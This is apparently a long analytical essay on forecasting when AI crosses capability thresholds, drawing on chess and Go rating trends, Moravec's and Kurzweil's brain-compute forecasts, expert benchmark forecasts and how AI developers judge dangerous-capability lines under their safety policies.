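Narayanan and Kapoor find a flaw in each way of defining AGI. Defining it by its effects, for instance as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, sets a threshold that nobody could test for in a laboratory, because those effects depend on laws and employers as well as on the model. For example, a medical researcher's job includes experiments on people, which we won't let an AI run alone however capable it is. Defining AGI by whether a system really understands the world gives researchers nothing they can observe directly.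 And a definition based on benchmarks encourages developers to build systems that pass the benchmarks without being useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate *capability*, which belongs to the AI system, from *power*, which people give it by letting it act. If people can always withhold power, no level of capability makes loss of control inevitable. This is the most disputable part of their argument, because it relies on companies continuing to supervise systems that would be cheaper and faster without supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor think business incentives mostly favour oversight and that regulation can strengthen those incentives.

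Their case against a single date for AGI is strong, but it doesn't rule out thresholds. They themselves expect AI to become able to automate most tasks at vastly different times in different sectors. They also concede that they could be wrong about AI rapidly improving itself, and they want systems that would give early warning of it. They object that definitions of AGI don't capture this kind of self-improvement, since either AGI or rapid self-improvement could arrive without the other.

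### Thresholds inside AI companies

AI research is the main area where a narrow ability could matter before most of the economy adopts AI. The companies that build the models are also the first to use them, so the usual delay in adoption hardly applies. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, agents across its research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked.

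Faster research would also bring every other threshold closer, whether or not any hospital or law firm had changed how it works.

The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic suggests that this has begun. METR credits AI with most of the gain. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to determine which explanation is right.

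None of this required AI to do the whole job. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration", according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

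Weak links seem to exist here too. Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the models improved only about twice as fast. Staff may be overestimating, since METR's earlier research found that people answer such questions inaccurately. But Demirer and colleagues also found large gains on individual tasks and a much smaller overall gain among ordinary programmers. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR's doubled pace applies to "well specified tasks", so progress on vaguer work could be slower.

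A narrow threshold can at least be defined precisely. The AI Futures Project defines its automated coder by whether a company would rather give up its engineers or its AI. No company will run that experiment, but it can ask its staff about smaller trades. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical and the trade slightly different, but asking it every few months would show whether the company was approaching the point where researchers would give up their whole team.

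### Forecasting the share of tasks automated

A forecaster could avoid choosing a threshold by predicting what share of tasks AI will be able to do each year. This works best if progress is gradual. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether progress is gradual, using more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US government's catalogue of occupations. Experienced workers evaluated AI's work on these tasks over 60,000 times. AI's success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The paper found little sign of AI suddenly mastering narrow groups of tasks, and describes progress as a rising tide.

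If the trend persists, they expect AI to complete most such tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030, at "minimally sufficient quality". A logistic curve through 60% and 70% gives a similar figure, 93% in mid-2030, but doesn't reach 99% until 2036. An employer who needs near-perfect work would therefore wait six years longer than one who can check and correct it. The sample contains only tasks that a language model could in principle do, so it leaves out physical work and much of the dealing with people, which may be the hardest parts of a job to automate. The results are good evidence that AI won't automate all the easier parts of jobs at once, but weaker evidence about whole jobs.

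Forecasters who predict the share of tasks AI can do must still choose which share matters. In the earlier example of many tasks with different thresholds, where compute starts at 27 and rises by one order of magnitude a year, AI can do half of all tasks after 3 years, 80% after 4.7, 95% after 6.3 and 99% after 7.7. The share never quite reaches 100%, because the thresholds follow a bell curve. Tom Davidson's model does include an end point, when AI can do all cognitive tasks. A summary of the model by the blogger snewman gives a median of 2.9 years for going from 20% of these tasks to all of them, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. A forecaster who knew exactly when AI would reach 20% could therefore still be wrong by a decade about when it would reach 100%.

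The measured share of tasks that AI has automated also depends on which tasks are counted and how they are weighted. When AI takes over part of a job, people spend more time on what is left and take on new work. If economists weight tasks by the hours people currently spend on them, automated tasks drop out of the count, and the share can stay low however much AI does. Economists can prevent this by fixing the list and the weights in a reference year, but then the list gradually stops matching the work people do.

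Forecasting the share is still an improvement, because researchers can measure it over time and correct the forecast, which they can't do with a single event that hasn't happened. An office that pays unemployment benefits might care about the year AI can do 30% of clerical tasks, while an AI developer cares about when AI can do the last few per cent of research. Both can take their dates from the same curve, but each needs separate evidence about how much changes at the share it chose.

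## Chess and Go as tests of dating a threshold from a trend

If a trend can date the crossing of a threshold anywhere, it should be able to do so in chess and Go, where the threshold is the measured strength of the best human player. Nobody knows how capable an AI must be to take over an office job. Chess tournament players have an *Elo rating*, a number based on their results, and programs can earn one in the same way. Before computers overtook people, forecasters could therefore see how far the programs were below the best human's rating. Go, an East Asian board game with far more possible positions, has ranks that serve the same purpose.

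A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. This is the logistic function again. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

### The rise of chess programs

| Year | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | First complete chess program | about 800 |
| 1980 | Best programs | about 2,000 |
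| 1984 | Best program on the Swedish list | 1,631 |
| 2006 | Best program on the Swedish list | 2,902 |
| 2020 | Best program on the Swedish list | 3,558 |

The 1957 rating is the least certain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) takes it from a book by Hans Moravec, whose source AI Impacts couldn't find. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) gives the figure for 1980. The other ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The 1984 figure is lower than the one for 1980 because the strongest early programs ran on supercomputers or special chips, while the association tested machines that people could buy.

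A straight line through the 1957 and 1980 ratings rises by 52 points a year and reaches 2,795 in 1995. Garry Kasparov had that rating when IBM's Deep Blue beat him in May 1997 (Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*). A forecaster in 1980 couldn't have known Kasparov's future rating, but could have used the 2,785 that Bobby Fischer reached in 1972.

Grace found that programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades, while L. Stephen Coles had estimated about 40 in 1994. At 40 points a year, the line from 1980 reaches Kasparov's rating in 2000 instead of 1995. But the trend was unusually steady. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked at the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten years of ordinary progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years, and the association that keeps the list had switched to faster computers at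 the same time.

Programs improved partly because computers got faster. A chess program searches through possible moves and replies, and each move by one side is a *ply*. Grace cites an estimate that searching one ply deeper requires about six times the speed. In the 1970s Ken Thompson isolated the effect of speed by playing versions of his program Belle against each other. He found that each extra ply added about 200 rating points, up to a rating of 2,000. Six times the speed is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling added about 77 points.

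The rating gain from each doubling of computer speed shrank at higher ratings. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, puts it at 30 to 60 points. If speed doubled every two years, faster computers would have contributed 15 to 30 of the 50 points a year. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, which tested old and new versions of the program Stockfish, attributes 30% to 50% of the progress to compute. Someone who extrapolated only computer speed would have expected the crossing too late, because better programming also raised ratings. The rating trend already included both.

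### Forecasts of a chess champion

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would surpass people at chess within ten years. *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) notes that it took four times as long. Simon had no trend to extend, since the first complete chess program dates from the same year. To go from a rating of 800 to champion level in ten years, programs would have had to gain about 200 points a year, four times the actual rate.

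The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated chess ratings to estimate when computers would overtake the best human players. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalled noting in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that programs were gaining about 45 points a year while the best human play hardly changed. Those rates implied that computers would take the lead in 1998, a year after Deep Blue's win.

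Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's creators, recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that he wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. The extra speed would let it search about 3.9 plies deeper. Hsu's *Cracking Go* puts the gain at 200 to 300 rating points per ply, which would raise a program rated 2,000 to between 2,770 and 3,160, around champion level. This gives no date, but a team that can build the machine can estimate fairly well when it will be ready. Hsu later called his conjecture partly true, because Deep Blue also gained strength from judging positions better and searching more selectively.

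The win shocked most people but not those who had followed chess computers closely, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Computer Chess Changed Programming*.

### Winning a match and being the better player

Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, after losing the first game (Internet Chess Club, 2025). He lost the 1997 rematch 3½–2½. Six games are too few to show who is stronger. A player rated 100 points below an opponent would win a six-game match about 13% of the time if there were no draws, and somewhat less often with draws.

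AI Impacts dates computers' lasting superiority at chess to 2006, nine years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. By then the program Rybka was rated 2,902 and Kasparov 2,851. Much of the delay comes from hardware, since Deep Blue had 480 custom chips and the Swedish association used ordinary computers. Kurzweil's predicted date of 1998 was one year late for the match but eight years early for superiority on an ordinary computer.

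The choice of data matters just as much. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts with the Swedish rating of 1,631 from 1984. At 50 points a year, a program starting there reaches 2,851 in 2008, two years after Rybka and eleven years after Deep Blue. Programs on the Swedish list play each other, not people, so their ratings may not match human ones exactly. A mismatch of 100 points would move the crossing by two years.

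### Go programs before 2016

Go players start at about 30 kyu, advance to 1 kyu, then move up through the amateur dan ranks. Professionals have their own dan ranks above these. A weaker player can receive a handicap of several *stones*, which are effectively free moves. Among amateurs, one rank is worth about one stone.

Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, according to Grace, but less steadily than chess programs. In an annual challenge against strong young players, the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't improve during another three years.

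Progress sped up in the mid-2000s with *Monte Carlo tree search*, in which a program plays out many random games from a position and favours moves that often lead to wins. In 2008 the program MoGo beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap, and programs later won with seven (British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*). By July 2014 Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with only four, according to *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014). If the handicap then fell by one stone a year, a program would need none by mid-2018. But *Go-bot, Go* observed that progress had slowed, and at half a stone a year the date would be 2022. The paper predicted only that programs would match the best players "eventually".

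The results in such handicap records aren't directly comparable. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, warns that its data mix several national rating systems and very different computers, including two-core laptops at one event in 2014.

People who relied on judgement disagreed widely about when a program would win at Go. In The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or more. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed ten years. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) reports that Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, gave a maximum of five years in early 2015.

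Hsu made a more detailed forecast in *Cracking Go* (2007), arguing that brute-force search could produce a champion-level Go machine within ten years. With better pruning of bad moves, a Go program could look 12 plies ahead, as Deep Blue had, but judging each final position might take up to a million times more work than in chess. He then identified three hundredfold gains in speed that could together make up the difference: newer chip technology and design, running 480 such chips together, and another ten years of hardware progress. Cotra later took the same approach with her biological anchors.

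Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the strength of Go programs in 2011 and expected them to become superhuman in four years.

### How far AlphaGo departed from the trend

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. A later version won all 60 of its games against leading players, and in 2017 an improved version beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 (Wu).

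*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates lasting superiority to 2017. AlphaGo's three wins against Ke Jie that year don't prove it, but by October a new version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the version he had faced. If the earlier version could have beaten him in more than 11% of games, the new one should have beaten him in more than half. So in Go, lasting superiority came about a year after the match against Lee, compared with nine years in chess.

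Even on a single machine, AlphaGo was far stronger than other Go programs. It won all but one of 500 games against them, and also beat them when they had a handicap of four stones, or four free moves (Google Research's *AlphaGo*). At the usual rate of about one stone a year, that handicap equals about four years of progress.

After AlphaGo's first successes, Uberdude reported in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* that the program Zen had beaten a 6-dan professional with a two-stone handicap. At a gain of one stone a year, Zen would have needed about two more years to win without a handicap, which again gives a date of about 2018. So AlphaGo's win over Lee probably came only about two years ahead of the trend. A jump of four stones moves the date by four years only if programs are at least four stones short of the threshold when it happens.

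Miles Brundage analysed the result the day before the match with Lee and attributed much of the jump to hardware. The smallest version DeepMind reported used 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, and Brundage thought it only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. The rating rose from about 2,200 for the smallest version to well over 3,000 for the largest. The number of graphics chips doubled 8.1 times between the two, and each doubling came with a gain of roughly 100 points, about the same as Grace had reported for earlier Go programs. DeepMind also had a large collection of human games and a team of 15 to 20 people, whereas one or two people had written many of the rival programs.

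But DeepMind's method mattered too. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. Brundage notes that it outperformed every earlier program even without tree search. A Facebook program that also used neural networks had improved by two or three dan in a few months. Earlier programs gained less and less from each doubling of compute, especially on clusters of separate machines, so DeepMind's hardware probably wouldn't have made them champions. The new method let DeepMind benefit from far more compute than its rivals used. Brundage could not tell how much better than its rivals AlphaGo would have been on equal hardware.

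He also made his own forecast by extending the relationship between graphics chips and rating to allow for about five minutes of thinking per move instead of two seconds. This gave a rating close to Lee's, which was about 3,500. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning, and it won 4–1. By then DeepMind had built the program and measured its strength, so he had far less to predict than someone making a forecast in 2011.

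### How wide the human range is

AI Impacts also found that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level in chess (1957 to 2006) and over 30 years in Go (from some time before 1987 to 2017). In StarCraft, programs took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts, 2020). Image classifiers progressed much faster, going from untrained to trained human performance in three years.

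A forecast of "human-level" chess would therefore have been almost useless without saying which human. Using AI Impacts' typical ratings, a program that started at 800 in 1957 and gained 50 points a year would have reached these levels:

| Human level | Rating | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | 1957 |
| Average player | 1,500 | 1971 |
| Professional | 2,200 | 1985 |
| Kasparov in 1997 | 2,795 | 1997 |

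Some of this range reflects practice rather than talent. A commenter on Grace's 2015 article points out that the best players may have trained much more than beginners. If everyone trained hard and the weakest were still ten stones behind the best at Go, a program gaining one stone a year would cross that narrower range in ten years.

A program can also cross the human range much faster than the long-run trend suggests. AlphaGo went from amateur to professional strength through more hardware alone. Brundage argues that if DeepMind had started AlphaGo 10 or 20 years later, the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap, because hardware would have been much more powerful. Decades of slow improvement in one game are therefore weak evidence that the next AI system will take decades to cross the human range.

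### Which forecasts came close

The table compares each forecast with the famous match (1997 for chess, 2016 for Go) and with lasting superiority (2006 and 2017).

| Forecast | Method | Predicted date | Error for the match | Error for superiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, chess, 1957 | Judgement | By 1967 | 30 years early | 39 years early |
| Kurzweil, chess, 1990 | Rating trend | 1998 | 1 year late | 8 years early |
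| Hut, Go, 1997 | Judgement | 2097 or later | At least 81 years late | At least 80 years late |
| Hsu, Go, 2007 | Compute requirement | By 2017 | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| Yamashita, Go, 2011 | Strength trend | 2015 | 1 year early | 2 years early |
| Coulom, Go, 2014 | Judgement | About 2024 | 8 years late | 7 years late |
| Bowling, Go, 2015 | Judgement | By 2020 | Within the limit | Within the limit |

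The two extrapolations did well, but Yamashita was partly lucky. Brundage says Go programs improved more slowly in the years after Yamashita's forecast, and an update in 2015 would probably have given a later date. AlphaGo's jump then made up for the slowdown. A shorter-range forecast from the same period did worse. In *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), a forum contributor expected a program to reach 7 dan on a Go server that September if progress stayed steady. Brundage mentions that a version of Zen briefly reached that rank in January 2016, more than three years later.

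Hsu was right about the date, but he expected the threshold to be reached by brute force, which AlphaGo didn't rely on. His estimate of the compute that brute force would need therefore turned out not to matter.

These seven forecasts also can't show how accurate such forecasts usually are. People remember Simon and Hut because they were so wrong, and Kurzweil retold his own success. Forecasts that extended a rating trend and missed by 15 years have probably been forgotten. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go, and thought the claim that experts believed victory was a decade away was arguably based on cherry-picked views. Chess and Go may also be unusually favourable cases, since easily measured abilities may, as Grace warns, improve faster than others.

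The chess record is good evidence that extrapolation can predict when a threshold will be crossed to within a few years, provided the threshold is on the same scale as the trend and progress has been steady for decades. The forecaster must also specify which crossing counts and allow for how much hardware someone will use to reach it. Extrapolating from the Swedish list would have dated Deep Blue's victory eleven years too late, even with a published rating for the world champion.

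## Dates for human-level ability from brain comparisons and expert tests

Chess players and chess programs share a rating scale, but no such scale covers human ability in general, so forecasters have had to use a proxy. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec chose the computing power of the brain and estimated when an affordable computer would match it. More recently, researchers have given experts a test and asked forecasters when AI would match the experts' score. Both methods have produced dates that we can now check.

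### The brain's computing power

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls getting a tenth of that for his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume.

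Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and the machine played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the chess result would fit a brain ten times as powerful just as well if Kasparov used a three-hundredth of it.

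In 1999 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, uses 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does and 10¹⁹ for one that models every neuron and connection in more detail.

### From the price of computers to a year

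Kurzweil wrote in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that the most advanced computers were about a million times simpler than the brain and that computers were doubling in speed every 12 months. A factor of a million is about 20 doublings, so the gap would close in 2019. He allowed that his estimate of the gap could be off by one or two orders of magnitude, which at that pace would move the date by only three to seven years.

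By 2005 he had a formula for S, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy in a given year:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40 / 6.00)^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11.00)

The exponent grows exponentially, so each doubling of S takes less time than the last. S reaches 10¹⁶ around 2023 and 10¹⁹ in about 2031. A thousandfold difference between estimates of the brain's computing capacity therefore changes the date by less than nine years, provided the hardware formula is right.

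Moravec made several forecasts over the years:

| Forecast made | Operations per second required | Budget | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10,000 | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | Before 2030 |

Between the first row and the last, the requirement rose a hundredfold, or about seven doublings, and the budget shrank by a factor of a few million, or more than 21 doublings. So most of the delay came from lower estimates of what anyone would pay.

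Moravec doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to do what a person could do. AI developers have since paid far more than that for a single training run, which makes sense for them because they can copy a trained model as often as they like. Moravec made the same point about robots.

### Whether the hardware and the ability arrived

| Forecast | Hardware | Human-level ability |
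|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s | On time, by 1998 | Absent |
| Moravec, 1988 | On time, by 2019 | Absent in 2019 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Not yet due | Expected by about 2048 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Missed in 2019 | Expected by 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Almost certainly missed in 2023 | Expected by 2029 |

Moravec's hardware dates have held up well. In 1998 the best supercomputers could do a few trillion operations a second, which was more than his 1970s estimate required. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) provides evidence for the date he gave in 1988. It cites an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed 1.1 × 10¹³ operations a second, which meets Moravec's target after allowing for inflation since 1988.

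The same computer was about 1,800 times slower than Kurzweil had predicted. He expected 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $4,000, or about $6,000 in 2019 money. His 2005 formula is a little closer, but it still gives about 500 times as much computation per dollar in 2019 as the iMac Pro provided. Graphics chips bought on their own provided more computation per dollar, but not enough to close the gap.

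The dates for abilities are harder to score. Moravec's 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, suggested that machines might reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade", which was at least 30 years too early. By 1998 he expected human-equivalent hardware in the 2020s, but thought AI would take about another half century to match people at what they do best, such as moving around and dealing with one another.

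Moravec still expected ability to follow hardware, as he thought it had in the past. Between 1960 and 1990, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second, and AI made little progress. Then their power began to double every year, and programs started to read text, recognise speech and drive cars across the country. In their exchange (Hanson and Moravec 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computers mattered. He argued that if progress depended on the median researcher's computer, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else.

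By the early 2000s several supercomputers exceeded the 10¹³ operations a second that Moravec had estimated in 1988 would match the human brain. Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintoshes for about $6 million. None of them produced anything like human intelligence, so the existence of the hardware was not enough. But Moravec points out that robotics researchers couldn't use these machines, so we don't know what they would have achieved with them.

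In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil also called processing power "necessary but not sufficient". He expected people to have largely mastered the software by 2029, mainly by scanning the brain and copying its methods. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* argues that he shows brain research is advancing quickly but never works out how many years it needs, so he gives no reason to expect the software to arrive at about the same time as the hardware.

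AI developers instead trained networks on text, using far more computation than either man's date allowed for. By Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, training Grok 4 took about as much computation as a brain performs in 1,600 years. Both men had predicted when computers would be powerful enough to *run* a mind. The computation needed to train one entered such forecasts later, with Cotra's biological anchors.

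Kurzweil has bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. He may well win, but he would then have been roughly right about the ability and badly wrong about the price of hardware. That would suggest that reaching the ability didn't depend on a computer as powerful as the brain costing $1,000.

AI Impacts raises a similar problem with Ray Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045, for the "singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability. He estimates that the computers made each year will match all living human brains in the early 2030s and exceed them a billionfold by the mid-2040s. He dates the singularity to the second point, but AI Impacts doesn't see why the first wouldn't already be disruptive.

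### Claims that are narrower than they sound

The score for Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 can depend heavily on the wording. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he judged 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct, but describes the scoring as difficult and contentious.

One dispute was over the prediction in Kurzweil's 1999 book that people would commonly use translating telephones by 2009. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Is Kurzweil's Future Arriving?*, he stood by this claim and by another that eyeglasses would have built-in displays. He said some such displays existed and that he had never claimed they would be common. A reader in 1999 could reasonably have expected more. "Translating telephone" could describe a phone that helps a tourist order dinner or one that can replace an interpreter, and the two may arrive many years apart.

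### When AI would match a team of virologists

A test with a fixed passing score removes most of this ambiguity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would outscore the best of five teams of virologists on the test.

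*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that the median respondent expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. In tests in April 2025, months after the survey, OpenAI's o3 already matched that team, so the median forecast was more than five years too late.

Models had passed an easier threshold even earlier. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, and that the first model to beat the median virologist came out in February 2024. An Anthropic model from October 2024 scored 33.6%, and o3 scored 43.8%. Someone who had seen the first two models' results would have had little reason to expect models to take six years to reach the team's level.

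The error mattered because the same respondents thought it would be dangerous for AI to reach the threshold. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team.

But matching virologists on this test means less than it seems to. Both the experts and o3 got most of the questions wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

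A laboratory trial is a more direct test of practical ability. In mid-2025 Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most of the forecasters surveyed slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They expected such an outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from the models.

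### Forecasts of other test scores

The institute also runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters. Late in 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

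The apparent five-year error rests on a 33% score from a single set of problems, and the benchmark's problems change over time. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems in total. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. Only the best score counts as the record, and if four such models tried, the chance that at least one would solve five or more is about 18%. The experts were probably too pessimistic, though perhaps by less than five years.

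The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, whose forecasts Hadshar put into Cotra's model, gives broader evidence. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored well above the forecasts on three benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. However, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they were about as accurate as the experts overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

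Panels aren't always too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that median forecasts for that year were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others, though one of the close forecasts, for OSWorld, looks a little worse now that Epoch has raised the actual score from 66.3% to 72.6%. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low. Based on the reasons respondents gave, Epoch thinks this was partly because they discussed how hard the test seemed instead of extending its existing trend.

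### Errors in opposite directions

Moravec's early dates were too soon because he expected ability to arrive with the hardware, or shortly after it. The panels' dates for test scores were mostly too late. People who start from a trend in computing may overlook the other things an ability needs. People who start from a hard exam may think about the expertise it takes to pass and give too little weight to how fast scores are rising. Epoch's finding about Cybench fits the explanation for exams, but there is little evidence for either explanation.

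The brain-based forecasts are not independent of one another. They come from two people who used much the same method, and Moravec's four dates are revisions of one forecast. The panel results are not independent either, since most come from one institute and several concern the same few years, when reasoning models raised scores on many tests at once.

The panel results also have a bias that will take years to disappear, because forecasts that are too late can be proved wrong sooner than forecasts that are too early. If a panel in 2025 expects AI to pass a test in 2032 and AI passes it within months, the error is visible immediately. If AI won't pass until 2040, nobody can count that error before 2032. The virology study covered 13 possible AI capabilities. When the institute published it, AI had reached one and probably a second, so the forecasts for the other 11 could still have been too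 late, too early or about right.

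## How developers decide that a dangerous-capability line has been crossed

The virology test gave a clear date because a model either outscored the best team or didn't. Dates are harder to set under AI developers' own safety policies, where the lines that trigger extra safeguards describe what AI could do in the world rather than a test score. Someone has to judge whether a model has crossed a line, and people who have seen the same data can disagree about when it did.

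### From a definition to a verdict

Developers first describe the line in writing. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic's 2025 policy called for stronger security if a model could help a state with moderate resources develop chemical and biological weapons. It called for a similar response if a model could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. A company can't directly test whether a model could help a state develop these weapons, so it chooses tests that stand in for parts of the work. Its staff then judge what the results imply about the danger the policy describes.

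In 2023 Anthropic promised that before training models at one safety level, it would define the next level and "warning sign evaluations" for it. By May 2025 its policy had general thresholds for the next level but not the detailed evaluations, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Version 3.0 of the policy relies on risk reports every three to six months, in which Anthropic presents its evidence and argues for its conclusions. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the policy's basic principle as flexibility plus a "strong argument", and says this means outsiders have to trust the company. Flexibility is useful because tests written years ahead may measure the wrong thing, but it also makes Anthropic's decisions harder to predict, because a forecaster has to guess what the company will find convincing.

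A developer can also decide that a model needs stronger safeguards without showing that it is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its "ASL-3" protections because the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested that "this might be possible". Anthropic did not apply the next level of protection, ASL-4, saying it had "ruled out" that the model needed it.

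The gap between failing to rule out a crossing and showing one can be long. Suppose a model crosses a line when it succeeds in more than half of a certain kind of simulated attack. The company rules the line out if a model exactly at the line would do so badly less than 5% of the time, and declares it crossed if such a model would do so well less than 5% of the time:

| Attempts | Successes that rule it out | Successes that settle nothing | Successes that show a crossing | Time from "cannot rule out" to "shown" |
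|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0–5 | 6–14 | 15–20 | 11 months |
| 200 | 0–87 | 88–112 | 113–200 | 3 months |

The last column assumes that success rates follow the METR curve used earlier, with a slope of 1 and time horizons doubling every four months. With 20 attempts, a cautious company would act almost a year before one that waited for proof. More attempts shorten the gap, but they can't show whether success in half the simulations is the right measure of danger to a real network.

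### OpenAI's cybersecurity levels

In 2026, OpenAI made several kinds of judgment about its models' hacking ability. In February it took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" in cybersecurity, according to the model's system card. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the next level up. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it declared Astra its first model at that level.

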